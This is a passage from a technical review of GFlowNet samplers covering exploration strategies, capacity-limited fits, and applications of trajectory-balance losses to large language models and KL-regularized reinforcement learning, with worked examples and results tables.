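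Local search can also make the fit worse. In 128 dimensions, adding it to one of the samplers whose networks also receive the slope of log R at each step widened the gap from 94 to 102. The upper bound improved by 13, which suggests better coverage, but the lower bound worsened by 20.

### A teacher that looks for errors

Stored points and local search both start from what training has already found. Kim, Choi and colleagues instead train a second GFlowNet, the teacher, to propose points where the main sampler, the student, has a large error. The teacher's score for a hypothesis is

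log (teacher's score) = log (ε + c · error²) + α · log R(x).

The error is the student's trajectory balance error before squaring. The factor c is 20 for hypotheses the student draws too rarely and 1 for all others. The small constant ε keeps the score above zero, and the last term directs the teacher towards high values of R.

Suppose Z is known and the student is the lopsided sampler, which puts probability 0.97 on 00. Its squared error is 0.47 at 00, 15.1 at 11, and zero at 01 and 10. If ε is negligible, a perfectly trained teacher would propose 11 about 99.8% of the time. As the student improves, the error at 11 shrinks and the teacher's target changes.

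A real teacher has to learn these scores from its own limited draws, so it can also miss a region. Unlike a replay buffer, though, it can generalise and may propose regions that neither network has visited.

The table compares the teacher with simpler methods, all using trajectory balance. The first two columns of results show how far the upper bound exceeds log Z. On the grids, a band of very low scores separates the highest-scoring points from a central area with moderately high scores.

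| Source of training points | 25 peaks in 2 dimensions | Manywell in 32 dimensions | 128 × 128 grid: error (× 10⁻⁵) | Four-dimensional grid: top points found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler only | 18.3 | 263 | 2.2 | 17 |
| Random noise added | 15.1 | 191 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Replay favouring high R | 12.1 | 215 | 4.5 | 120 |
| Replay favouring large errors | 1.8 | 46 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Teacher | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 247 |

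The teacher was clearly best on the two continuous targets. On the 128-by-128 grid, replay favouring high R found all 676 top points but doubled the error, so a method can find a region and still give it the wrong probability. The four-dimensional grid has about a million points, and the scoring formula puts 1,296 of them in the top class. Even the teacher found only 19% of these, and its measured distance from the target was almost the same as with on-policy training.

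Later tests were less favourable. Kim, Seong and colleagues, who share an author with the teacher paper, call the method "highly unstable" on large problems and attribute this to the teacher's changing target. On Manywell in 128 dimensions, again with samplers that use the slope of log R, training with a teacher left a gap of 277 after 370 million evaluations, compared with 94 after 300 million without a teacher.

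Malek and colleagues also found that changing the teacher's settings from the published ones often caused numerical failures on larger grids. Their simpler version scores each path by R plus a multiple of the main sampler's loss. It was about as accurate as the original on three grids and much less sensitive to its settings.

In a test with nested brackets, on-policy training missed nearly all of the valid strings of 16 brackets, while the loss-guided sampler found all but about five. For strings of 48 brackets, the loss-guided sampler found about 7,550 valid strings and on-policy training found 54.

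At 24 brackets, on-policy training produced about 15,300 distinct strings and the other method about 7,800, but the difference may only reflect how many draws each count covers. A perfect sampler would produce about 15,400 distinct strings in 16,000 draws and 7,850 in 8,000, so both methods may have been close to perfect.

The benefit was much less clear for causal diagrams. With 13 variables, the loss-guided sampler scored 0.57 at distinguishing real arrows from absent ones, the on-policy sampler scored 0.56, and random guessing would score 0.5.

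Adding a teacher changes the answer to one of the three questions about independence, namely whether training credits a network for the points it visits. The student gets no such credit, because its update takes each proposed point as given and corrects the error there. The teacher does, because its score is high exactly when it brings the student to a point where the student is wrong, so it is trained to steer the student's visits. The teacher's target values also depend on the student's outputs, but the student's target does not depend on the teacher.

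### Markov chains as scouts

Kim, Seong and colleagues use Markov chains instead of a trained teacher. They train a diffusion sampler in four stages:

1. Many Markov chains explore R in parallel, guided by its slope, and store the points they reach.
2. The sampler trains with trajectory balance, alternating between its own draws and the stored points.
3. The chains run again, this time with a bonus for points unlike those used in training so far. The bonus is the error of a small network that learns to imitate a fixed random network, since this error tends to be large on unfamiliar inputs.
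4. The sampler restarts from fresh random parameters, keeping the stored points and the estimate of Z, and trains again.

The restart counters the network's tendency to stay with whatever it learned first. In an ablation, continuing from the old parameters gave worse results.

The bonus affects only where the chains go. Some earlier methods add such a bonus to the sampler's own reward, which shifts the distribution it learns. Here the loss still uses the original R, so the stored points can be in the wrong proportions without changing the target. A sampler fitted directly to the chains' points, with the whole budget used to run the chains, failed to learn the target in 128 dimensions.

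On Manywell, the full method used 20 million evaluations of R, while its competitors used 100 to 370 million. It reduced the gap to 16 in 64 dimensions and 70 in 128, compared with 27 and 93 for the best competitors. The gap in 128 dimensions is still large.

The wider coverage also came with a worse lower bound in 128 dimensions, at 614 against 643 for a sampler trained on-policy with the reverse KL. The on-policy sampler's upper bound was far worse, at 1,160 against the new method's 685. The on-policy sampler probably fitted the modes it had found more closely but missed more of the others. The new method uses half its updates on the chains' points, which leaves fewer for improving the fit to the sampler's own draws.

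### Giving the missing part to another sampler

Several recent methods directly define what a second sampler should cover. Dall'Antonia and colleagues train GFlowNets one after another, each on the part of R that the earlier ones leave out. For example, the sampler from the previous section fits 00, 01 and 10 perfectly but never draws 11, and its learned Ẑ is 51. Subtracting its implied scores from R leaves a score of 49 at 11 and zero elsewhere. A second sampler trained on this remainder should always draw 11 and learn a Ẑ of 49. Drawing from the first sampler 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time then reproduces the posterior exactly.

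The second sampler's target depends on what the first learned, but the first is frozen, and the two must still add up to R. On a two-ring target, the second sampler cut the error from 0.0017 to 0.0003.

The peptide results depended heavily on the form of the loss. At a noise level of 0.3, one form raised the number of promising peptides from about 5,000 to 60,000, and another lowered it to 163. Training also slows as samplers accumulate, because each new one usually needs backward paths from all its predecessors.

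*Avoid What You Know*, published in February 2026, trains both samplers together. The second sampler, or explorer, should draw in proportion to R (or a power of R) only where the main sampler's implied score is too low. In the example above, its target is again 11 alone. The paper argues that teachers and novelty bonuses waste draws on regions the main sampler already fits well, partly because their scores also include R.

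In several experiments, a score counted as "too low" if it was below a fifth of R, so the explorer stopped exploring a region once the main sampler gave it 20% of its proper score. The main sampler then had to learn the rest from its own draws. If the threshold is at most R, the explorer's share of the training points falls to zero once the main sampler is exact.

Among about 10^13 candidates, the method found roughly ten times as many promising peptides as its competitors, which included a teacher. This is one of the strongest exploration results of 2026, but it doesn't show whether the method samples the peptides with the right probabilities. On grids small enough to check, the method also fitted the target better than the alternatives.

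*Avoid What You Know* also proves that if both samplers have collapsed onto the same region, the average update pushes the explorer out of it. But the push can be very weak. If a single logit controls whether the explorer leaves, and the probability of leaving is 0.0001, the gradient is only about 0.00007, so the explorer still relies partly on random steps.

*Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, October 2026) divides the space before training. One network learns a separate sampler for each part, and the program blocks any step that would make the assigned part unreachable. If we divide the four hypotheses by the number of true answers, 11 has a part to itself. Training then visits 11 whenever it selects that part, whatever the network's initial probabilities. The program selects parts mostly in proportion to their estimated shares of Z, but sometimes uniformly, so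 that a low early estimate doesn't exclude a part.

On a row of 256 positions with a peak near each end, an ordinary GFlowNet needed more than three times as many training steps as this method to fit the target about as well. When the task was to generate sets of items, dividing the sets by size more than halved the number of steps. Each step took about as long as without the division, so the method takes much less computing time than training a second network.

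The main difficulty is choosing how to divide the space, because the program must be able to tell whether a half-finished hypothesis can still reach its assigned part. Da Silva and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem is easy for some divisions, such as those based on size. But a part of a very large space can itself be very large, and its sampler can still miss modes within it.

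### When exploration stops paying

Some problems don't need a second sampler for exploration. On a four-dimensional grid with only four positions per side, Malek and colleagues found the same average error with and without their loss-guided second sampler. On larger grids, once the methods had found all the modes, their errors fell at similar rates. Malek and colleagues suggest dropping the second sampler at that stage to save computation, but a developer can do this safely only if the number of modes is known, as it was in their tests.

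None of these methods guarantees coverage of a large space, because they all depend on clues that a target may not provide, such as a slope in R, a similarity to known hypotheses or a helpful way of dividing the space. Suppose one 120-bit string has half the posterior probability and all the others have equal scores. The other strings' scores don't indicate where it is, so a billion evaluations would have less than one chance in 10^27 of finding it.

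## If the network cannot be exact, which wrong answer does training choose?

A sampler is capacity-limited if no setting of its network's parameters reproduces the posterior. More exploration can help a sampler that has missed a mode it could represent, but a capacity-limited sampler will remain inexact no matter how many points exploration supplies from every region.

If a sampler has enough capacity, the distribution of points visited in training affects only how quickly it reaches the posterior, as long as that distribution has full support. When capacity is limited, lowering the squared error at one point eventually raises it at another, so how often training visits each point determines how the remaining error is distributed.

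### Fitting a straight line to a curve

This problem also occurs in regression. Suppose that y = x² exactly and we fit a straight line by least squares. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 3, the best line has a slope of 5. More data will not make the slopes equal, because each line is the best fit for its own range. If the true relationship were a straight line, every range would give the same slope.

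*Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a model as well specified if its fitted parameters don't depend on the distribution of the inputs, and misspecified if they do. It adds that real models are never perfectly specified and differ only in how misspecified they are.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, credit the econometrician Halbert White with working out the theory of misspecified models in articles from 1980 onwards. White's 1982 article concerns maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. With enough data, the estimate approaches the member of the model family with the smallest forward KL from the truth. In regression, that KL is an average over inputs, so changing their distribution can change which member is closest.

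In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied what happens when a model's training inputs have a different distribution from its inputs in use. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) extend that work in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. They prove that for a broad class of well-specified models, given enough data, no method can beat ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The training inputs still affect the size of the error, but the error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. If the model is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood can produce a worse fit than necessary on the inputs seen in use. Giving more weight to examples whose inputs are more common in use than in training can then work better, and Ge and colleagues prove that this is optimal in certain worst cases.

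That remedy requires knowing which inputs will matter, but a posterior sampler has no outside list of hypotheses on which it must do well. Weighting each hypothesis by its posterior probability would be natural, but the posterior is what the sampler is supposed to find.

### Two answers chosen independently

For the four hypotheses, the simplest capacity-limited sampler draws the two answers independently. A GFlowNet does this if it draws the first answer and then draws the second using a network that does not take the first as input. The sampler has two adjustable numbers, each answer's probability of being 0, whereas an arbitrary distribution over four hypotheses needs three. Under the posterior, the answers agree 98% of the time. Independently drawn answers can agree nearly that often only if both are nearly certain.

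Suppose training visits all four hypotheses equally often and learns Ẑ. Changing one answer from 1 to 0 multiplies R by 49 if the other answer is 0, and divides it by 49 if the other answer is 1. Because the visits are uniform, these two effects cancel, and the best fit gives each answer a probability of 1/2. Ẑ settles at 28, although the true Z is 100.

Minimising the forward KL leads to the same sampler. With independent choices, the forward KL is smallest when each answer has the same marginal probability as under the posterior, where each answer is 0 half the time.

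On-policy training ends somewhere else, because on average it follows the gradient of the reverse KL. The reverse KL is 1.27 for the even spread, but about 0.67 if each answer is 0 with probability 0.976, or if each is 1 with that probability. The run reaches one of these two solutions, depending on where it starts and on its early draws.

| Distribution | 00 | 11 | 01 and 10, each | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
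|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Even spread | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| Leaning towards 00 | 0.953 | 0.0006 | 0.023 | 0.67 | 2.96 |

Half of the even sampler's draws are combinations that together have only 2% of the posterior probability. The leaning sampler almost never draws 11. The two samplers are about equally wrong by total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), with 0.48 for the even sampler and 0.49 for the leaning one.

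The two runs produce different samplers only because they weight the points differently. Both use the same scores and the same squared-error loss. Both visitation distributions also have full support, so missing points don't explain the difference.

Other fixed visitation distributions give answers in between. If 70% of visits go to 00 and 10% to each of the other three, each answer is 0 with probability 0.74.

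Learning Ẑ matters here too. Suppose the program fixes it at the correct value of 100 and visits all four hypotheses equally. Four solutions then have exactly the same loss, one leaning towards each of 00, 01, 10 and 11, with each answer about 71% certain. This happens because the correct probabilities have a lower average logarithm than an even spread, and the sampler can lower its own average by leaning in any direction. A capacity-limited sampler can therefore have several solutions even when its visits are fixed.

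### How a sampler's own draws hold it in place

To see why the leaning solutions persist, suppose that training learns Ẑ and works in rounds. In each round, the program holds the visits fixed, fits the network to them completely, and then draws the next visits from the new sampler. If each answer is currently 0 with probability s, choosing 0 for one answer raises log R by log 49 in the fraction s of visits where the other answer is also 0, and lowers it by log 49 in the rest. The fitted log-odds of 0 are therefore (2s − 1) · log 49.

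| Round | Starting from 0.60 | Starting from 0.50 | Starting from 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 0.976 | 0.50 | 0.024 |

Each limit is a fixed point, meaning the best fit to the sampler's own draws is the sampler itself. Ordinary on-policy training, which takes many small steps, has the same fixed points. The one at 0.50 is unstable because any small deviation from it grows.

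Retraining similarly moved the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run away from 60% and towards 10% or 90%. Those forecasts changed what the depositors did, whereas the sampler never changes the scores and affects only how much weight each one gets.

The next table gives the average squared error of both samplers under both sets of visits, with Ẑ refitted each time.

| Sampler | Uniform visits | Visits from the leaning sampler |
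|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 3.79 | 0.68 |
| Leaning towards 00 | 10.65 | 0.033 |

Each sampler has a lower error than the other when both are measured on its own visits. A developer who compared each run's own training loss would see 3.79 against 0.033 and might conclude that the leaning sampler was more than a hundred times better.

Two stable solutions appear only if the answers depend on each other strongly enough. In this symmetric example, combinations in which the answers agree must be more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable as those in which they disagree. Below that ratio, on-policy training also ends at the even spread.

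The sampler can settle on the less probable mode. Suppose 11 is twice as probable as 00, with posterior probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.33. If a run starts with each answer having a 0.90 probability of being 0, it still moves to a fixed point near 00, where that probability is 0.96.

The number of fixed points can also grow quickly. With ten separate pairs of questions like this one, each pair can settle into either of two solutions, which gives 1,024 stable solutions overall. Each of these puts about 61% of its probability on a single combination of all twenty answers. The posterior gives that combination less than 0.1%.

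Mixing in uniform visits weakens the effect but doesn't remove it at the usual levels. If 10% of visits are uniform and the rest come from the sampler, each answer in the stable solutions is about 90% certain. With 20% uniform, the figure is 85%. The solutions merge into the even spread only when about half the visits are uniform.

### Does the order of the samples matter?

*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) claims that a GFlowNet's final flows depend on the order in which training uses its paths. Yu treats each update as moving the current flows part of the way towards flows that fit the latest path. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the latest path has a weight of 0.1 in the resulting flows, and a path from 50 updates earlier has about 0.0005. Yu bounds the final error by a weighted sum of the errors of the flows fitted to each path.

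This doesn't establish the claim. The result is an upper bound on the error, and two orderings with different bounds can still end at the same flows. The derivation also uses a first-order approximation and drops the leftover terms. Fitting a single path gives only one equation, which leaves most of the network's flows undetermined.

Yu uses a matrix to describe how an update to one flow affects the others. The most restrictive step is replacing this matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that training on one flow leaves all the others unchanged. This is true of a table with a separate entry for each flow, but a neural network shares parameters. The simplification therefore omits the interference between points that forces a capacity-limited network to compromise.

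Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, add that Yu's loss functions are not the squared log ratios that practitioners use, and that Yu's formula for trajectory balance omits the backward probabilities, apparently by mistake. Yu's argument still gives a reason to expect recent paths to have more influence when the step size stays constant, but that effect fades if the steps shrink.

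When the sampler draws its own training points, their order can have a lasting effect. Suppose the independent sampler starts at 1/2 for each answer, Z is known, and the step size is 0.1. If the first draw is 00, the update raises the probability of 0 for each answer to about 0.517. The next draw is then 00 with probability 0.267 and 11 with probability 0.233. If the first draw is 11, these two probabilities swap. Later draws can easily reverse such a small difference, but training amplifies it on average, so the early draws influence which solution the run reaches.

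If the visits are fixed and Ẑ is learned, this sampler's loss has only one minimum. The order of the draws can then move the sampler around that minimum, but the sampler still converges to it if the step sizes shrink suitably.

### What more training can remove

A sampler may be inaccurate because its network is limited or because it needs more training. Shen and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee of correct sampling does not establish how well a sampler performs when training stops early.

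Hu and colleagues separate the two sources of error mathematically. For each path, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the flow calculated from the beginning and the flow calculated from the end. They split this imbalance into a part that small changes to the parameters could remove and a remainder that they could not. The gradient depends only on the removable part. Their bound, slightly simplified, is

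forward KL + reverse KL ≤ D · (√C · ε + k · g).

Here D is the total absolute difference between the sampler's path probabilities and the correct ones. The coverage factor, C, is the largest ratio, over all paths, of a path's share of that difference to its share of the training visits. The size of the remainder is ε, the size of the gradient is g, and k depends on how sensitively the network responds to its parameters. Further training can reduce g to zero, but ε stays unless the parameters reach a region where the network fits better.

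Hu and colleagues prove that ε is zero under any training distribution when the sampler has a separate parameter for every choice. If coverage is also finite and their other conditions hold, training can stop only at the correct distribution.

We can check the bound on the independent sampler if we fix the order of the two answers so that each hypothesis has one path. At the even spread with uniform visits, the gradient is zero, ε is 1.95, D is 0.96 and C is 1. The bound is therefore 1.87, exactly the sum of the two KL divergences in the earlier table.

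At the solution leaning towards 00, the gradient is again zero and ε is only 0.18, because the program measures it on the sampler's own draws. But the point 11 accounts for half of the difference from the posterior and only about 0.06% of the visits, so C is about 870. This makes the bound about 5.3, while the true sum is 3.6. A small remainder is therefore reassuring only if training covers the points where the sampler is wrong.

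Hu and colleagues also analyse visits that change as the sampler learns. Each change in the visits alters the weights in the loss, which can undo part of the progress from the previous update. They prove that the loss still falls to a level set by the remainder if the visits respond weakly enough to each update, and they suggest replay, exploration or slower updates to keep that response weak. The theorem limits the final loss but doesn't identify which solution training reaches, so it would hold equally for a run that leans towards 00 and one that leans towards 11. Hu and colleagues add that nobody has yet verified the conditions for practical neural networks.

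### A network that cannot tell two steps apart

da Silva and colleagues give an example in which the limit comes entirely from the network. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a graph neural network, which describes each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. If two possible new edges join nodes with identical descriptions, the network must give both edges the same probability. Suppose one edge leads to a graph with R = 4 and the other to a graph with R = 8. The correct flows are 4 and 8, but the network has to divide the total evenly and send 6 to each.

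One experiment used graphs with eight nodes, each connected to three others. Adding one edge led to one of two graphs, with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The standard network gave each graph a probability of 0.5, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. The network could represent only an even split, so changing the visits would not have changed the result.

Da Silva and colleagues solved this problem by giving the network a description of the graph that each step would lead to, much as Shen and colleagues had done to improve generalization. The modified sampler learned the correct probabilities. Da Silva and colleagues also proved that the standard networks can approximate any distribution over trees (connected graphs without loops) if the sampler builds each tree one edge at a time. Whether a network is large or flexible enough therefore depends on the target and on how the sampler constructs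 its hypotheses.

A separate experiment gave more weight in the detailed balance loss to steps with fewer possible completions. Training converged faster than with the ordinary loss on two of four tasks and performed about as well on the other two. Reweighting would be expected to have this kind of effect when the sampler has enough capacity.

### Samplers trained away from their own distribution

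Atanackovic and Bengio tested how much the source of training points matters for ordinary neural networks. They used three scoring rules on their small two-coloured graphs. The easiest depended on the number of nodes of each colour, a harder one on the colours of each node's neighbours, and the hardest on small groups of fully connected nodes.

They trained separate samplers on graphs chosen uniformly, with a preference for high scores, in proportion to the sampler's current probabilities, or where its errors were largest. They used a uniform backward policy to create a path for each chosen graph, so even choosing graphs by the sampler's current probabilities didn't reproduce the paths it would have taken. The samplers could visit every graph in these runs, so missing data can't have caused any differences between them.

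The choice had a large effect on the harder tasks. Some samplers learned the probabilities very slowly or failed to learn them in the time available, but the scores implied by their flows remained accurate. This is probably because a graph's implied score depends only on the flow into that graph and the probability of stopping there, whereas its sampling probability depends on every choice leading to it. An error of 10% in the same direction at each of 20 steps would change a path's probability by a factor of 6.7.

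Atanackovic and Bengio also replaced part of the sampler's policy with a uniform policy, trained to produce all graphs equally often. On the two harder tasks, the sampling probabilities were most accurate when all the paths came from the sampler, and even a small replacement could make them worse. The implied scores were most accurate when all the paths came from the uniform policy. On the easiest task, small replacements made little difference. Samplers for grids and for strings of up to 15 bits also learned the right probabilities from other sources of points.

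On the harder tasks, the visits seem to determine which quantity the network gets right, as they would if limited capacity forced a trade-off. But another of their experiments suggests that capacity was not the main problem. They computed the exact flows and trained networks to predict the correct forward policy directly. These networks recovered the distribution fairly well, even though training left out 10% of the graphs, and they were usually more accurate than a GFlowNet trained on-policy. The main exception was the hardest task, where the GFlowNet did slightly better by one of the two measures. If similar networks can represent good policies, much of the damage from other training points probably comes from the difficulty of learning through the GFlowNet loss.

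On larger problems nobody can compute the exact flows, so developers need less direct tests. They can train a larger network on the same points for the same length of time. If its probabilities differ substantially from the original network's, the original may have lacked capacity, although larger networks can also be easier to train. Developers can also keep training two runs of the same network, each on its own fixed set of visits. If the results converge, the earlier difference came from unfinished training. If they still differ once both gradients are small, and both sets of visits cover all the important regions, the network is probably making a different compromise in each run.

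## What changes when the sampler is a large language model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can easily continue a text, but filling a gap is harder. Suppose we fix the first and last sentences of a story and want a middle sentence. The model can compute the probability of the whole story for any middle sentence we propose, but sampling middle sentences in proportion to those probabilities would require a sum over all possible middle sentences. This is the posterior-sampling problem again, with pieces of text as the hypotheses.

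### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, applied GFlowNets to this problem. In their main use, X is a question, Y is its answer, and Z is a chain of reasoning from one to the other. The score R(Z) = p(XZY) is the joint probability of the question, reasoning and answer under a frozen language model, which is the unnormalized posterior over chains. They trained a copy of the model to draw chains in proportion to R.

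Left-to-right generation has only one path to each string, so there is no backward policy to choose. A chain can also stop after any token, so the program can compute R for an unfinished chain as if it ended there. Dividing R by the sampler's current probability of stopping estimates the flow at that point. The loss, a form of sub-trajectory balance, compares these estimates. The targets are therefore partly bootstrapped, but every comparison includes R.

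The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the datasets were small.

| Task | Training data | GFlowNet | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing story sentence | 900 stories | 3.4 out of 5 for coherence | 2.7 |
| Label a film review as factual or opinion | 10 labelled reviews | 71.4% correct | 64.3% |
| The same | 50 labelled reviews | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Add and subtract three numbers | 50 worked solutions, 1,000 answers | 95.2% | 72.1% |
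| Add and subtract five numbers (longer than in training) | The same | 40.7% | 12.8% |

Because the scorer is frozen, a different sampler would not change R. The update takes each chain as given, so it doesn't reward the sampler for which chains it visits. But the result of training still depends heavily on which chains are visited. In the arithmetic task, the replay buffer started with the 50 worked solutions. Without them, accuracy on three-number problems fell from 95.2% to 22.6%.

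The arithmetic results also show that a fixed target can be bad. For the problem 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the frozen model gave a log score of −2.39 to a chain that only repeats the problem, and −11.72 to the correct steps. An exact posterior sampler would therefore write the useless chain about 11,000 times as often as the correct one. A model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that maximises reward, learned to write such chains.

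Hu and colleagues attribute their method's better results to matching the whole distribution instead of a single mode, but their own scores make this doubtful. A sampler that solves 75% of four-number problems can't be matching R closely if R usually favours useless chains as strongly as it did in all three examples they print. The sampler more likely stayed close to the worked solutions in its buffer, so its accuracy is good evidence that it learned arithmetic but not that it learned the posterior.

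### Rewards and a reference model

Later work mostly uses a different score. A frozen reference model, usually the model before this stage of training, acts as the prior, and a reward r(y) for each answer y takes the place of the log likelihood:

R(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The same distribution is the exact solution of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A smaller β gives the reward more influence.

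*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) used this target to divide the work between processors. Some generate and store answers using slightly outdated copies of the sampler, while another trains the sampler on the stored answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, training raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to 54.6% in 82 minutes on four processors. The only method with comparable accuracy took nearly 50 times as long.

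The reference model and the rule for checking answers don't depend on the sampler. The program estimates Z from 20 answers to each question, using the sampler's probabilities, but an error in this estimate shifts the targets for all 20 answers equally. The target also changes because β falls from 0.014 to 0.004 during training, but the developers set this schedule in advance, so it doesn't depend on the sampler.

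In theory, trajectory balance can learn from answers of any age, but recent answers helped in these runs of a few hundred steps. On a summarization task, the sampler's win rate was 67% when it used the newest answers for 40% of its training questions, and 82% when it used them for 50%.

Fawkes and Hartford tested a longer delay. They trained four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems for 300 steps, using answers from copies that were 50 steps old. Training was stable with their losses, but an optimised version of PPO gave inconsistent results. Losses closer to the forward KL kept the answers more varied but lowered the reward somewhat. The answers were also more varied on harder competition problems, but all the models scored so poorly there that it's hard to say whether the variety was useful.

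### A target that depends on the other answers

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also combines trajectory balance with a frozen reference model, but its target depends on the sampler. The program draws eight answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation, and multiplies by 15, which serves as 1/β.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its normalised reward is 2.65. If seven are correct, each correct answer has a normalised reward of 0.38. The same correct answer therefore has a lower target when the sampler's other answers improve. If all eight are correct, every normalised reward is zero and the reward has no effect on that update. A learned estimate of Z can absorb shifts common to all the answers to a question, but only after it has adjusted to them.

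Dividing the log probabilities by the answer's length, which Zhu and colleagues do to keep training stable, changes the target again. At zero loss, the sampler's probability for an answer is

p_ref(y) · exp(length × (15 · normalised reward − log Ẑ)).

If the inner bracket is 0.01, the sampler should give a 100-token answer 2.7 times its reference probability and a 1,000-token answer 22,000 times its reference probability. So two answers with the same reward can have very different targets because one is longer.

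The method's gradient ignores how changes to the sampler affect which answers it visits. The method weights older answers by their probability under the current sampler, but a stop-gradient treats these weights as constants. A squared error doesn't need such weights to have the right minimum, but removing them lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 35.6% to 26.7%.

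A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, a related method that compares several answers to each question. The model did worse than both on one benchmark. Another language model judged its solutions to be almost twice as varied as PPO's. These results don't test whether the answers occur in the proportions the target specifies.

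*GFlowRL* (2026) argues that the learned log Z acts largely as noise for much of training at this scale. It drops the estimate and reports stable training of larger models, including sparse ones, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) applies sub-trajectory balance to reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words. It gives more weight to stretches where the sampler is less certain, which does not change the target.

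### When the reference or the scorer moves

Updating the reference model during training creates a more serious dependence. Fawkes and Hartford describe the loss used for the Kimi language models, in which the reference is the copy of the sampler that generated the answers. Suppose two answers start equally probable, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.1. With a frozen reference, the better answer should have a probability of 73%. If the sampler instead fits its target perfectly in each round and then becomes the next reference, the probability rises to 88% in the second round and 99.3% in the fifth. It keeps rising because each round counts the same reward again, just as uncorrected sequential estimation counts an observation more than once.

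Developers who want only the highest reward may not mind this, but an updated reference also preserves accidental errors. If the sampler happens to stop giving a correct answer, the next reference gives that answer a low probability, and so does the next target. A frozen reference would keep the original probability, so the error could still be detected if that answer ever came up in training.

*GFlowPO* (2026) trains a language model to write prompts. During training, it updates a memory in the model's context, which changes both the prior and the sampler. If that memory contains prompts the sampler produced, the target again depends on the sampler's earlier draws.

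The sampler can also supply the reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without an answer key, where an answer earns a reward if it agrees with the majority of the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. In a vote of nine, the wrong answer wins about 73% of the time, so training will usually reinforce it. As a remedy, the paper excludes the answer's tokens from the update, so that the reward can change only the reasoning before them. It proves that this prevents collapse under its assumptions, but the votes still come from the model, so a different sampler would produce different rewards.

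### A target with few answers

Even a frozen target may allow little variety. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings of KL-regularized reinforcement learning specify a concentrated target. Their argument follows from the formula for R: the odds between two answers under the target are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β).

The table applies this to a question with two correct answers, one of which the reference model rarely gives.

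| Answer | Reward | Reference model | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 1 | 20% | 40.4% | 99.0% |
| Rare correct answer | 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 79.8% | 59.2% | 0.02% |

Lowering β removes the wrong answer, but the common answer stays 100 times as probable as the rare correct one in every column. A perfect sampler for the last column would give the common answer 99 times in 100, which a developer could easily blame on poor exploration.

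Unequal rewards can concentrate the target much more. At β = 0.001, the value Fawkes and Hartford used for their language models, a difference of 0.01 in reward between two answers multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by about 22,000. If the reward comes from an imperfect model of human preferences, an error of that size can determine which answer gets almost all the probability.

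*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that this kind of regularization prevents mode collapse. It proves that the ideal solution gives some probability to every answer the reference model allows. This is true, but the probability can be too small to matter. With β = 0.001, lowering an answer's reward by 0.1 divides its odds by more than 10^43.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability, which makes the ideal probabilities proportional to the rewards. Without a KL penalty, the two correct answers in the table would then be equally probable. This remedy changes the target, so it would be wrong for a developer who wants the original posterior.

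### Telling a narrow target from a narrow search

For two particular answers, a developer can separate these explanations without knowing Z:

1. Choose an answer the sampler often gives and one it seems to have lost.
2. Calculate the odds between them under the target, using the reference probabilities and the rewards.
3. Compare these with the odds under the trained sampler.

In the example above, the target odds are 100 to 1. If the sampler's odds are also about 100 to 1, the rare answer is rare because the target gives it little probability, and more exploration won't help. If the sampler's odds are a million to one, the rare answer's probability relative to the common one is 10,000 times too low. The cause is then poor exploration, unfinished training or limited capacity.

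The lost answer has to come from another source, such as the reference model, a different model or a person. Two different strings may also express the same solution, because people can word it in many ways. To compare whole solutions, one can draw many answers from the reference model, weight each by exp(r/β), and group them by method. Each method's share of the total weight then shows how much variety the target contains. When rewards are only right or wrong and β is small, the weighting is equivalent to keeping only the correct answers.

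Another test is to add lost answers to the replay buffer until the sampler produces them regularly, then return to on-policy training with the same target. If the answers remain, the earlier run probably failed to find them. If they disappear again, the cause is more likely the target or the network's capacity.

### What a billion responses made possible

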